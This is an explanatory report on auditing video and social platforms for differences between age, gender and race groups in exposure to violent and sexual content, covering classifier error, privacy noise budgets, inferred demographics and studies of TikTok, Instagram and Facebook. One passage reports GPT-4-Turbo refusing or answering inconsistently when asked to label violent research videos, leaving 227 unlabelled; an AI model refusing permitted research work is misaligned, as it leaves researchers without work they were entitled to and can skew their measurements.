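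An auditor with access to the platform's records could determine whether it suppresses harmless videos about sexual health more often than other harmless health videos. Independent raters would first select, for example, 500 videos of each kind. The platform would then report how many of each it had made ineligible for recommendation. If it reported 60 sexual health videos and 5 others, it would be suppressing 12% of the first group and 1% of the second, regardless of its stated policy.

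### Checking a platform's score query by query

Auditors can properly test the platform's labels even when each query needs approval. They could ask for a random sample of impressions from each group, without viewers' identities or exact times, so each row would contain little more than a link to a public video. The sample should come from impressions rather than the catalogue, because a classifier may make different mistakes on popular videos than on obscure ones.

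Several raters would then label the videos without seeing the score. Auditors could copy the protocol of Mokhtari and colleagues, who hid the clips' file names, which gave away the official labels, showed one annotator 20 clips twice to test consistency, and froze everyone's answers before comparing them.

The auditors could include their labels in the code of the next query. The platform would match these labels to its classifier's scores and return four counts for each group: sensitive videos the classifier flagged, sensitive videos it missed, harmless videos it flagged, and harmless videos it did not flag. These counts give r and f at a chosen threshold and reveal almost nothing about any individual viewer.

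A simple random sample would have to be large. To estimate a 90% detection rate to within 5 percentage points, auditors need about 140 truly sensitive items. If 2% of impressions are sensitive, they must label about 7,000 impressions from each group. The faster of Mokhtari and colleagues' two annotators took 2.3 hours to label 50 clips. At that rate, one person would need about 320 hours to label 7,000. Sampling more heavily from high-scoring videos reduces the work, as it does at Pinterest, but auditors also need some low-scoring videos to find sensitive content the classifier missed.

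The platform can prevent auditors from checking the classifier's scores by forbidding them to view raw items. A reported share of 4.7% could then occur if no content were sensitive and the classifier wrongly flagged 4.7% of impressions, or if 5.2% of impressions were sensitive and the classifier caught 90% of them with no false flags. Auditors could not distinguish these cases from the scores alone, however many queries they ran.

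Auditors who are banned from watching the sampled videos could label videos of their own and ask the platform to run its classifier on them. This would reveal any bias in the classifier, but its error rates might be different for the videos in real feeds. The platform's staff could also label the sample, but this would make the audit less independent. A ban is reasonable for private videos and illegal material, but much harder to justify for videos that anyone can watch on the platform's website.

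Independent labels can also be wrong. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic posts about cryptocurrency, applied the Rogan–Gladen correction treating different sets of human labels as the truth. The share of educational posts was 12.7% using one annotator's labels, 24.0% using the other's and 19.5% using the agreed set. Participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026) argued that classifiers flag queer people's bodies regardless of context, and raters who share the same assumptions would confirm those flags. Auditors can reduce this risk by using raters from several communities and publishing each group's results separately.

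### Material that outsiders can't label

Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, so auditors can't collect a sample to test a classifier. They could also acquire some by accident if they download videos in bulk. Leu and colleagues note that the organisation behind LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5 billion images with captions, withdrew it after researchers found thousands of suspected instances of such material in it. Auditors may have to settle for the platform's count of the impressions that known illegal files received before removal, and they can't check that count themselves.

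Lawful pornography is also hard to use as test data. Leu and colleagues measured false flags but not misses, partly because they lacked reliable test data and partly because downloading and possessing such images raised ethical concerns. Their audit therefore can't show whether the classifiers also miss more explicit pictures of one gender than the other. If they do, the correction needs a separate r for each group as well as a separate f.

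Watching violent material can also harm the people who label it. Jo and Wojcieszak warned participants about the risks, let them withdraw at any time, and regularly checked on the students' emotional state and workload. Having a language model do most of the labelling, as Pinterest does, spares people much of this material, but some models refuse to judge it. GPT-4-Turbo's refusals and inconsistent answers left 227 of Jo and Wojcieszak's videos without a label even after a second attempt. If models refuse the most explicit videos most often, excluding those videos would lower the measured exposure of the group that sees the most of them.

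## Whether restricted data can reveal differences between groups

Correct labels show which videos were violent or sexual, but measuring a disparity between groups also requires data on who saw them. Platforms guard this data closely and may add noise to it, merge small groups, or release none of it. The Dailymotion audit, for example, had no data on viewers. Figures on concentration are a poor substitute for viewer data. Whether a comparison between groups remains valid under these restrictions depends mostly on group size and how the auditor words the query.

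### Noisy scores for chosen groups

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022) are optimistic that restricted data can reveal differences between groups. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, they want platforms to let auditors query the relevance estimator, the model that predicts how likely a user is to engage with an item. The auditor uploads a trial item and a separate list of users for each group, using people whose group is already known, such as volunteers who gave their age. The platform scores the item for every listed user, holding factors such as the time of day constant, and sorts each group's scores into a histogram. It adds random noise to the count in each bar and returns the noisy counts for the auditor to compare.

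The worked example is a job advertisement, but the item could be a fight video and the groups could be 15-year-olds and 30-year-olds. If the video scored in the top band for 40% of the 15-year-olds and 25% of the 30-year-olds, the recommender would favour it more for the younger group. Differences in who happened to be online couldn't explain the gap. However, a high score doesn't guarantee that anyone sees the video, because a moderation filter might remove it first. One fight video also can't represent all violent content.

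Imana and colleagues also calculate how many people the auditor needs in each group:

without noise: n ≥ (2 ÷ α²) × ln(2gs ÷ δ)

with noise: n ≥ (8 ÷ α²) × ln(3gs ÷ δ)

Here α is the largest gap between groups that the auditor would accept as fair, g is the number of groups, s is the number of possible scores and δ is the allowed chance of error. With a gap of 0.2, two groups, 100 possible scores and a 5% chance of error, the auditor needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it. Adding noise for privacy therefore requires about four times as many people, and this factor provably never exceeds 6.34.

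The sample needed is probably much smaller than the proof suggests. The proof divides the permitted error equally between sampling and noise, and halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the required sample. But the noise uses very little of its half. The amount of noise depends on a privacy parameter, ε, with smaller values giving more noise and stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, the noise changes a bar's count by at most 6 people 95% of the time, which is 0.3% of a group of 1,879.

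The required sample size depends far more on the size of the gap than on the noise. A gap of 0.2 is 20 percentage points, but two groups' exposure to violence might differ by only 2 points. Detecting a gap that small (α = 0.02) would take 100 times as many people, about 188,000 per group. That is the worst case, and rare content would require fewer people, but probably still more than an auditor could recruit as volunteers, so the platform would have to supply the sample. Nobody has yet tested the proposal on a real platform, and Imana and colleagues leave that to future work.

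### What happens to an audit when the data get worse

Zaccour and colleagues used simulations to test audits with restricted data. They built one model to predict whether people released on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years, and another to predict whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They audited both models for racial disparities, using records of about 7,750 parolees and 66,500 New Yorkers that the models hadn't been trained on. They also made a version of each case with a large artificial disparity.

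The simulated auditors had one of three levels of access. Some received only a table for each racial group with counts of the model's correct and incorrect predictions. Others received individual records with the model's predictions. The rest received individual records without predictions and had to train their own copy of the model.

Audits of the complete data gave a 95% interval for each measure of disparity. Zaccour and colleagues then degraded the data and counted how many of the new estimates still fell inside that interval. The averages for auditors with individual records were:

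| What the auditor received | With predictions | Without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the records | 68% | 69% |
| 3% of the records | 22% | 23% |
| All records, one predictor missing | 60% | 25% |
| All records, six predictors missing | 26% | 24% |
| 1% of one group's key values missing | 72% | 25% |
| 20% of one group's key values missing | 6% | 21% |

These percentages aren't accuracy rates, because an estimate can fall outside the interval and still lead to the right conclusion. The paper does give error rates for small samples. When the true difference between the groups was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed a disparity against the wrong group, as did 25% of samples of 500 people.

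Adding noise to the group tables did the least harm. With the full samples, all estimates stayed inside the interval at ε = 0.5, 95% did at ε = 0.1, and only 40% did at ε = 0.01, which is unusually strict. With samples of 1,000 people, only 18% stayed inside the interval at ε = 0.1, but samples that small do badly even without noise.

Synthetic records, which software generates to statistically resemble those of real people, did worst, with only 4–9% of the resulting estimates falling inside the interval. In data from one generator, PrivBayes, groups appeared equal even when the model was heavily biased. Data from the other three showed some of the disparity but understated it. Synthetic data are therefore fine for testing code, but a platform that offered synthetic viewing logs in place of real answers could hide the differences an auditor was looking for.

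Tables of totals can provide evidence of discrimination. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables to study the Dutch tax authority's algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. Its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

Neither of the simulated models was a recommender, and some of the results apply to recommenders better than others. Missing predictors matter less in an exposure audit, because the log already records what the platform showed and auditors don't have to rerun the model. Gaps that affect one group more than another matter just as much. For example, if a log omits a mobile app that teenagers use more than adults, a comparison of the two groups could be badly wrong. The good result for noise is the hardest to apply. Each person appeared only once in the tables, so the noise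 had to hide a single count, but one viewer can get thousands of recommendations in a month.

### How much noise an exposure count needs

Suppose a platform sets ε at 0.5 and counts at most 50 impressions per viewer. Adding or removing one viewer can then change a total by up to 50. The standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away on both sides, with a scale of

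50 ÷ 0.5 = 100

The chance that the error exceeds t impressions is e^(−t ÷ 100), so 95% of errors are within 100 × ln 20, or about 300 impressions.

The noise is the same whatever the size of the group, so it distorts the figures for small groups more. Noise of 300 impressions is an error of 30% for 1,000 viewers with 1,000 sensitive impressions, but only 0.3% for 100,000 viewers with 100,000. If every viewer contributes 50 impressions in total, the true sensitive share is 2% in both groups, but the platform would usually report between 1.4% and 2.6% for the small group and almost exactly 2% for the large one.

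The difference between two small groups includes the noise in both totals, and its error is within about 410 impressions 95% of the time. With 1,000 viewers in each group, an auditor could distinguish shares of 2% and 4%, which are 1,000 impressions apart. Shares of 2% and 2.5% are only 250 impressions apart, so noise could easily hide or reverse the difference.

The limit's effect also depends on how the platform applies it. If the platform counts all of a viewer's impressions but caps violent ones at 50, it discards most of the violent impressions of the heaviest viewers, as in the earlier example from LinkedIn. If it draws 50 of each viewer's impressions at random, someone whose feed is 20% violent contributes about 10 violent impressions, however much they watch. The result is close to the average of viewers' individual sensitive shares, which gives heavy users no more weight than anyone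 else.

Counting the people who saw a violent video needs much less noise than counting impressions, because each person changes the count by at most one. The noise scale falls from 100 to 2, and 95% of errors lie within 6 people. If 300 of 1,000 viewers saw any violence, the auditor's estimate would usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the true 30%. The platform could also group viewers by whether they saw 0, 1–4, 5–19, or 20 or more violent videos. Each viewer belongs to only one group, so releasing all four counts uses no more of the privacy budget than releasing one. The counts would also show whether heavy exposure fell on a few people, without limiting the number of impressions counted per viewer.

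### Dividing the budget

An audit needs more than one answer. If the total budget is ε = 0.5 and the auditor divides it equally between queries, the noise in each answer grows in proportion to the number of queries:

| Queries | ε for each | 95% of errors within | Error for 1,000 sensitive impressions | Error for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 300 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1,500 | 150% | 1.5% |
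| 10 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 300% | 3% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 15,000 | 1,500% | 15% |

After ten queries, the answers for the small group are useless, while those for the large group are still good. With other kinds of noise, the error grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of queries, but the privacy guarantee is slightly weaker. These kinds of noise help most when there are many queries.

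Splitting the privacy budget across repeats of the same question gives a less accurate result than asking once. The average of ten answers at ε = 0.05 has about three times the typical error of one answer at ε = 0.5, though both use the same total budget. Auditors should therefore ask each important question once, with as much of the budget as they can spare.

Auditors can also save budget by combining queries. Suppose an auditor wants separate counts of violent, sexual and other impressions for each of six age groups. Running 18 separate queries, each with an equal share of the budget, would make the counts very noisy. But if every impression belongs in exactly one of the 18 cells, the platform can release the whole table for the same budget as one total, because adding or removing a viewer still changes the counts by no more than 50 altogether. Videos that are both violent and sexual would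 need their own category.

### When a small group disappears

Many platforms also refuse to report on groups below a minimum size. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule in LinkedIn's internal system for measuring fairness. The system also requires legal approval and bans certain measurements. These rules partly guard against someone working out an individual's data by subtracting one total from another.

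A minimum group size can exclude a group that is large enough to study when results are broken down by several characteristics. Suppose a platform has 40,000 viewers, of whom 200 are non-binary, and reports results only for groups of at least 100. A national comparison by gender would include the non-binary viewers. But if the auditor asked for results by gender, six age groups and 13 regions, those 200 people would be spread over 78 cells, with fewer than three in each on average. The platform would then report no results for them, even if they saw twice as much violence as everyone else.

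A platform that hides the figure for a small group may have to hide a larger group's figure too. If it published a region's total and the figures for men and women, anyone could find the small group's figure by subtraction. To prevent this, it would have to withhold another number, such as the figure for women.

For counts of people, an auditor can often learn more about small groups when noise is added than when a minimum group size is enforced. At ε = 0.5, an auditor could learn the reach of violent content among 90 viewers to within about 7 percentage points, whereas a minimum of 100 would give no answer. Adding noise to impression totals wouldn't help here. If the 90 viewers contributed 50 impressions each, the usual error of up to 300 impressions would also be nearly 7 percentage points, but sensitive content would make up perhaps 2% of impressions.

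Zaccour and colleagues think auditors need at least several hundred people per group, even with good data. They also point out that groups defined by several characteristics at once may include the most vulnerable people, who need the closest study and the strongest protection.

### When nobody has recorded the group

Platforms usually ask for a date of birth, but many don't know their users' gender and few know their race. Someone then has to guess the missing gender or race from names, places or behaviour.

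First names can be a good guide to gender. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited the tool recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn, using a paid basic version and working without LinkedIn's permission. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 queries and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. They guessed gender from first names, mostly using US Social Security records, and the guesses matched manual labels for 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked.

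For some LinkedIn searches, the auditors could see nearly the whole pool of candidates and compare women's share of the top places with their share of the pool. Women were under-represented in the top 25 in nearly every such search, but the gap had mostly closed by about the hundredth place. If LinkedIn had released only gender totals for the first 100 candidates, those totals would have hidden most of the disparity. Women also dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 more often than men when the auditors repeated a search on later days.

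Race was much harder to infer. When the auditors used software to sort candidates into four racial categories by name, its labels matched human labels only about two-thirds of the time, so they compared non-Hispanic White candidates with everyone else.

Auditors can guess job candidates' gender from the names recruiters see, but they can't measure exposure to violent videos this way because nobody outside a video platform sees its viewers' names. An outside auditor could guess an uploader's gender, but only the platform or volunteers could supply information about the audience.

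### How wrong guesses change the gap

When auditors guess people's demographic groups, wrong guesses mix the groups they want to compare. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) used data on 100,000 North Carolina voters to test a common method of estimating race from surname and address. Of the people the method labelled Black, 47% were White, and 14% of those it labelled White were Black. About 3% of the people under each label were neither Black nor White.

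Suppose violent videos make up 4% of what Black viewers are shown, 2% of what White viewers are shown and 3% of what everyone else is shown. With those error rates, an auditor would measure about 3.0% for the group labelled Black and 2.3% for the group labelled White. The measured gap would be 0.7 percentage points instead of the true 2, and the measured ratio would be 1.3 instead of 2.

Imana and colleagues study audits in which the auditor runs two advertisements for the same audience and compares who receives them. They prove that wrong race labels always shrink the measured skew in these audits. If there is no real skew, the auditor correctly finds none. The proof assumes that the algorithm responds to people's true race and that everyone in a group is equally likely to be mislabelled.

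An auditor who knows the error rates can partly reverse the mixing, much as with classifier errors. Imana and colleagues do this for advertisements using error rates from people whose race is known, and in their simulations the correction revealed skew that did not show in the raw figures. The correction also magnifies random error, by a factor of nearly three when it turns a measured gap of 0.7 points back into 2 points. The error rates also need to come from a population like the one in the audit, and North Carolina's voters may be very different from a platform's users.

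Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race to the company, and they may not be typical. When LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, it got the direction of disparities right but not their size. It now uses surnames and postcodes to estimate the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial and ethnic categories, without assigning anyone to a single group. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Osoba and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method.

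If pᵢ is the probability that member i belongs to a group and vᵢ is the outcome for that member, the group's average is

Σ pᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ

Someone with a 70% chance of being in a group counts as 0.7 of a member. One team at LinkedIn holds these probabilities, and another holds the outcomes. The second team encrypts the outcomes in a way that still allows addition and multiplication by known numbers. The first team, which can't read the outcomes, multiplies each one by the matching probability and adds up the results. The group's average outcome is this sum divided by the sum of the probabilities. The first team multiplies both sums by the same random number and sends them to the second team, which decrypts them and divides. The random number cancels, so the second team learns only the average.

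Osoba and colleagues use this to test whether LinkedIn ranks results equally well for viewers of different races. The formula would work just as well if vᵢ were the share of viewer i's feed that is violent, so a video platform could compare exposure by race without storing any viewer's race.

LinkedIn also randomises members' self-reported race before using it. With six categories, the chance of keeping the true answer is e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 5). At ε = 0.5, that would be 25%, and each of the five wrong answers would have a 15% chance. Adding noise to each person's record therefore destroys much more information than adding noise to a total, but nobody has to be trusted with the true answers during the calculation.

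LinkedIn identifies a disparity only if the groups' 95% intervals do not overlap. This rule is cautious. In the earlier example of 1,000 labelled impressions per group, the shares were 2% ± 0.9 and 4% ± 1.2 percentage points. These intervals overlap slightly, so LinkedIn would not identify a disparity, although a direct test would, because the interval for the difference, 2 ± 1.5 points, excludes zero.

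### Place and behaviour as clues

Neither firm labels nor probabilities solve the problem of bias. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 viewers each. In the first, 80 viewers belong to group A and 20 to group B, and in the second the numbers are reversed. The platform knows only where people live. It can label all viewers as members of their neighbourhood's larger group, or it can give each viewer an 80% probability of belonging to that group and a 20% probability of belonging to the other.

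| Who is shown more violence | True gap | Gap with labels | Gap with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the first neighbourhood (4%, against 2% in the second) | 1.2 points | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Group A in both neighbourhoods (4%, against 2% for group B) | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | 0.72 points |

If exposure depends on where people live, perhaps because the recommender promotes local crime news, using labels overstates the gap, while using probabilities estimates it correctly. If exposure depends on group membership itself, both methods understate the gap, and using probabilities understates it more. An auditor who doesn't know why exposure differs can't tell which case applies. A survey asking a few thousand viewers about their group would help if the sample were representative.

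Behaviour is the riskiest basis for inferring a viewer's group in an exposure audit because it can produce a disparity where none exists. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers and 200 of 1,000 adults see many fight videos. Software that estimates age from viewing habits labels all 400 as teenagers and everyone else correctly. The platform would then report that a third of teenagers and no adults see many fight videos, although the true figure is 20% for both. Auditors should therefore ask how the platform determined each viewer's age, and reject any estimate that relies on exposure to the videos they are studying.

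Declared ages can be wrong. If 10,000 of a platform's 30,000 child users claimed to be adults when they signed up, an audit by declared age would count them as adults. They may also see more sensitive content than other children because the platform's age limits don't apply to them. If sensitive content made up 8% of what they saw and 4% of what the other children saw, the true average for children would be 5.3%, but the platform would report 4%.

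### A set of queries for age groups

Suppose a video platform has 20,000 viewers registered as under 18 and 200,000 registered as adults. Its staff must approve every query, and it also sets a total privacy budget of ε = 1 for four weeks of data. An auditor who wants each age group's sensitive share could submit these queries:

| Query | ε | What a refusal would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of viewers in each age group, including those with no recorded age | 0.05 | How much of the audience the other results describe |
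| 50 random recommendations per viewer, counted by age group, kind of content and score band | 0.5 | Every age group's sensitive share |
| Viewers in each age group with 0, 1–4, 5–19, or 20 or more sensitive recommendations | 0.1 | Whether many people see a little or a few see a lot |
| First 50 recommendations to each new account, counted by age group and kind of content | 0.2 | Whether the gap exists before viewers build up a history |
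| Videos eligible for recommendation, counted by kind of content and score band | None | Whether the recommender amplifies or suppresses sensitive content |
| A random sample of recommended videos from each age group, for labelling by hand | None | Whether the platform's labels are equally accurate for each group |

These queries use 0.85 of the budget and leave 0.15 for following up unexpected results. The count of eligible videos needs no noise because it contains no information about viewers. The platform can't add noise to the sample for labelling because auditors need links to real videos, so its staff would have to check that the sample identifies nobody.

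The main query would be precise. Under-18s contribute up to 1,000,000 recommendations, and the error in each cell would be within 300, or 0.03 percentage points of the group's total, 95% of the time. The histogram of viewers would usually be accurate to within 30 people per band. The query about new accounts would be the least precise. If 2,000 of them belonged to under-18s, each count would have an error of up to about 750 in 100,000 recommendations, or 0.75 points. A difference between 2% and 4% would still be detectable, but not a much smaller one.

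A platform might approve a query but change it so that it hides the answer. For example, it could say that data on children are too sensitive and offer only a combined group of everyone under 25. If the sensitive share were 4% for 20,000 viewers under 18 and 2% for 80,000 viewers aged 18–24, the combined figure would be 2.4%. From that figure, the auditor couldn't tell whether the children's share was twice the young adults' share or equal to it. Privacy would be a weak reason for this change, because a group of 20,000 is easily large enough for added noise to protect each child.

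The platform could also insist on a single score for violence and sexual content combined, like Dailymotion's. The auditor then couldn't tell which type of content caused a difference between age groups. If the platform offered only a ratio, such as "under-18s see 1.5 times as much as adults", the auditor wouldn't know how large either group's share was.

If the platform refused to provide a sample of videos for labelling, every figure in the audit would be weaker, but the auditor could still report differences in the platform's own scores. Without the count of eligible videos, the auditor could compare the age groups with each other but not with a baseline. An auditor allowed only one query should choose the table of 50 recommendations per viewer and ask for a separate row for people with no recorded age. The size of that row would show roughly how many viewers the comparison leaves out.

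## Who is shown violent and sexual content, and why

Researchers don't have tables like that from the large platforms, so they have had to use test accounts, volunteers, surveys and court documents to work out who sees violent and sexual content. They know much more about age than about gender or race, because an auditor can change an account's age by entering a different birth date.

### Accounts aged 13 to 40

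Saffari and Pierri ran one of the most recent comparisons by age, using TikTok accounts registered as 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. The accounts scrolled the main feed between 30 December 2025 and 11 January 2026. In April they scrolled it again and also searched for words such as "blood", "fights" and "nudity". The table gives the share of videos that were harmful, under a broad definition with 13 categories, while the accounts were only scrolling, which for April means before each search.

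| | Age 13 | Age 16 | Age 19 | Age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, January | 24.5% | 23.4% | 22.5% | 22.6% |
| France, April | 9.5% | 18.9% | 6.7% | 21.8% |
| Italy, January | 27.9% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 37.2% |
| Italy, April | 44.2% | 34.4% | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| Sweden, January | 23.7% | 35.7% | 38.4% | 30.0% |
| Sweden, April | 12.5% | 16.8% | 23.2% | 11.1% |

In January, TikTok showed the Italian 13-year-olds' accounts much less harmful content than the 19-year-olds' accounts. In April it showed them more than six times as much. An auditor who had run only one round would have reported a large age gap in Italy, but its direction would have depended on the month.

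Random variation in which videos the researchers labelled can't explain the reversal. The April intervals, 34–58% for age 13 and 1–13% for age 19, do not overlap even after allowing for differences between accounts. TikTok may have changed what it recommended, or the accounts may have drifted as their histories grew. The three accounts in each group ran at the same time, so they could have drifted together, in which case they would provide little more evidence than one account.

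The January results are more consistent when content is grouped by TikTok's own rules. In all three countries, the 13-year-olds' accounts got the smallest share of content that TikTok restricts to adults (12.2% in France, 17.2% in Italy and 8.6% in Sweden) and the largest share of content that it bans for everyone. If age made no difference, the youngest of the four ages would get the smallest share of restricted content in all three countries only one time in 64. This is decent evidence that the age restrictions have some effect, though nobody chose this test before seeing the data. The restrictions seem to do little for 16-year-olds, whose accounts got more restricted content than the 40-year-olds' in France and Italy and nearly as much in Sweden.

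Searching removed most of the protection. When the French 13-year-olds' accounts searched for the chosen words, the share of harmful content rose from 9.5% to 41.5%, and TikTok showed no warning or block. Restricted content alone made up 24–35% of search results for 13-year-olds across the three countries. After the searches, harmful content in the feeds returned to roughly its earlier levels.

These results are mostly about sexual content. Of 1,591 videos that at least one version of the automated labelling flagged, the model classed 623 as sexually suggestive, 60 as nudity and 145 as shocking or graphic. This breakdown is rough, because the model's main category matched the human labellers' for only 29% of the videos that both identified as harmful.

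### Whether 13-year-olds see more than 18-year-olds

*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) found that younger accounts were recommended more harmful videos. The study compared accounts set up for 13- and 18-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Each account played 300 English-language videos for about 20 seconds each, and researchers labelled the videos by hand. With scrolling alone, 15% of YouTube's recommendations to the younger accounts were harmful, compared with 8.2% for the older ones. On TikTok the figures were 7.8% and 5.7%.

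Harmful content here included misinformation, hate speech and spam. The closest category to violent and sexual content was "sensitive and mature themes", which covers nudity, graphic content, sexual services and cruelty to animals. The younger accounts' share of this category was higher on TikTok (3.3% against 2.7%) and YouTube (5.0% against 2.3%), but lower on Instagram (3.8% against 5.0%). It was also lower on YouTube when the accounts searched as well as scrolled. The main finding, that children see more harmful content, therefore doesn't hold consistently for violence and sex.

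The gaps are also based on very few accounts. A total of 3,000 videos implies one account for each combination of platform, age and behaviour, but the published percentages come in steps of a sixth of a point, which implies 600 videos and therefore two accounts. Even with 600 videos per age, the TikTok gap of 2.2 points has a margin of error of ±2.8 points. The overall YouTube gap is too large to be explained by sampling error of that size, but it could still be due to one or two unusual accounts.

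Labelling may have added to the gap. Four researchers each ran their own set of accounts, and a second person checked a label only if the first had called the video harmful. A strict labeller who handled more of the younger accounts could have made it seem that those accounts were shown more harmful content than they were. The YouTube accounts for 13-year-olds also used the least restrictive parental settings, so the result applies to children with little supervision.

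*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) found that TikTok's enforcement did little to protect under-18 accounts, according to Saffari and Pierri, whose own audit shares an author with that paper. It is more plausible that children get inadequate protection than that platforms show them more harmful content than they show adults.

Testing many more accounts would help settle the matter. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) draws on an experiment with 396 child and teenage profiles in 12 conditions across YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, an average of 33 per condition. One unusual account affects the results much less in a group of 33 than in a group of two. But the experiment collected only about 20 links per profile, and the researchers downloaded the videos in October 2023, at least four months after the platforms had recommended them. Some videos had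 disappeared by then, and if the platforms had removed the worst ones, the remaining videos would understate what the profiles saw.

### Sexual search suggestions and unwanted nudity

Other investigations tested only children's accounts, so they can show that a platform exposes children to sexual content, but not whether children see more of it than adults do.

The campaign group Global Witness set up seven TikTok accounts in the UK posing as 13-year-olds, with the app's restricted mode switched on. It used factory-reset phones with no search history (Nicolaci da Costa, *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*, CNN). Three accounts received sexualised search suggestions as soon as the group used the search bar, and it reached pornography within a few clicks on all seven, according to Newser's *TikTok Search Prompts Expose Teens to Adult Content* (2025).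 Some of the videos showed penetrative sex, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*.

TikTok said that it acted as soon as it knew of the problem and that it removes about nine in ten rule-breaking videos before anyone sees them. But WJBC reported that Global Witness got sexualised suggestions again when it repeated the test in July and August 2025.

Seven accounts are too few to estimate how common the problem was. Even if they were a random sample, the three that got these suggestions immediately would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 10% to 82%. But the test is unusually informative about the cause, because a new account on a wiped phone follows nobody and has no history, so its first suggestions can't have come from the user's past choices.

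Fortune (2026) described a 2025 report with similar findings for Instagram, where researchers' teenage accounts received recommendations that included graphic sexual descriptions and brief nudity. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025) found that 83% of the content in TikTok's separate mode for children under 13 wasn't directed at children, and that some videos were inappropriate. A cooking video made for adults would count towards the 83%, so the figure doesn't measure harm.

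Surveys can reach many more people than test accounts. Nearly one in five Instagram users aged 13 to 15 told Meta in 2021 that they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images on the platform. The figure became public in February 2026 in a filing in a federal lawsuit in California (Claims Journal, 2026). About 8% of the same age group had seen someone on Instagram harm themselves or threaten to do so, according to Shepparton News.

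This figure measures reach, and it is one of the few measures that separate unwanted exposure from exposure people sought. But Instagram users can see nudity in private messages and comments as well as in recommendations, so the figure can't be attributed to the recommender. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in his deposition. Teenagers may misremember what they saw or disagree about what counts as a sexual image. These problems make the exact figure uncertain, but they would have to be severe for the experience to be rare rather than widespread.

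Lawsuits by 29 states may make more of Meta's internal research public. The states sued the company in 2023, and Fortune (2026) reported that the trial for four of them began in August 2026, with the other 25 to follow.

### The violent Reels of February 2025

In late February 2025, Instagram filled some users' Reels feeds with videos of killings, accidents and cruelty to animals. One user counted around 70 murders in a day's recommendations, according to 404 Media's *Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence*. The Korea Times (2025) reported that some people received the videos even with the setting meant to filter sensitive content turned on. Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error.

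The episode is strong evidence that a platform's systems can expose people to violence without any change in what they want to see, since thousands of users would not all develop an interest in gore in the same week. It doesn't show whether some groups saw more of this content than others. PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) noted that Instagram declined to reveal the scale of the problem, and the complaints on social media came only from people who chose to post them.

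An auditor with Meta's impression logs could check whether the error affected teenagers more than adults. If the error affected only some users, for technical reasons unrelated to their tastes, such as which server handled their requests, the auditor could also run something close to an experiment by comparing affected and unaffected users to see how the extra violent content changed what people watched afterwards.

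The error had this effect only because the videos were already on Instagram. Between February and April 2025, CBS News identified more than 600 accounts that packaged real violence into short videos. People who posted such videos said that advertisers barred by Meta, including gambling sites and crypto apps, paid them to insert promotions. Users are therefore exposed to violence partly because people can make money by uploading it.

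### A panel that measured who saw what

The best model for measuring group differences among real people is a study of advertising. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) followed 132 active Facebook users in the US for three months each. A browser add-on recorded every ad in their desktop news feeds and Facebook's explanation of whom the advertiser had targeted. People then labelled 32,587 of the ads.

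Each month, participants also said which ads they disliked and why. They particularly disliked four kinds, which Ali and colleagues called problematic: deceptive ads, clickbait, ads that Facebook's rules appeared to prohibit, and ads on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. The method can be applied to violent or sexual videos, but the results can't, because none of the categories is specifically about violence or sex.

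The researchers modelled the problematic share of each person's ads as a starting value plus an adjustment for each characteristic. The starting value was 12%, for a white, non-Hispanic man born in 1980 or later without a degree. Being born before 1980 added 5.1 percentage points (95% interval 2–8), while being a woman subtracted 6.4 (4–9), mainly because women saw fewer financial ads. Exposure was also uneven between individuals. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of the deceptive impressions, while 60 received 80% of the neutral ones.

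To check whether advertisers had caused the group differences by targeting older people or men, Ali and colleagues repeated the analysis using only ads that advertisers had left open to all US adults, about a fifth of the total. The share of problematic ads was still 7.7 points higher for older participants and 5.9 points lower for women. Facebook's delivery system must have contributed, because it alone determined which eligible people saw each ad.

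The results for race and ethnicity are less certain. Black participants saw 1.3 points more clickbait overall, but the difference was not significant among untargeted ads. Hispanic participants saw 2.8 points more deceptive ads among untargeted ads, but not overall, and only 16 participants were Hispanic. Each set of models also estimated 36 differences, so about two would probably look significant by chance.

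Showing that Facebook's delivery system contributed also doesn't show that it treated people differently because of their age or gender. It may have sent more clickbait to older participants because they had clicked on more of it before. Women may have seen fewer untargeted loan ads because other advertisers outbid the lenders to reach them. The add-on couldn't record those bids, or anything people saw on their phones.

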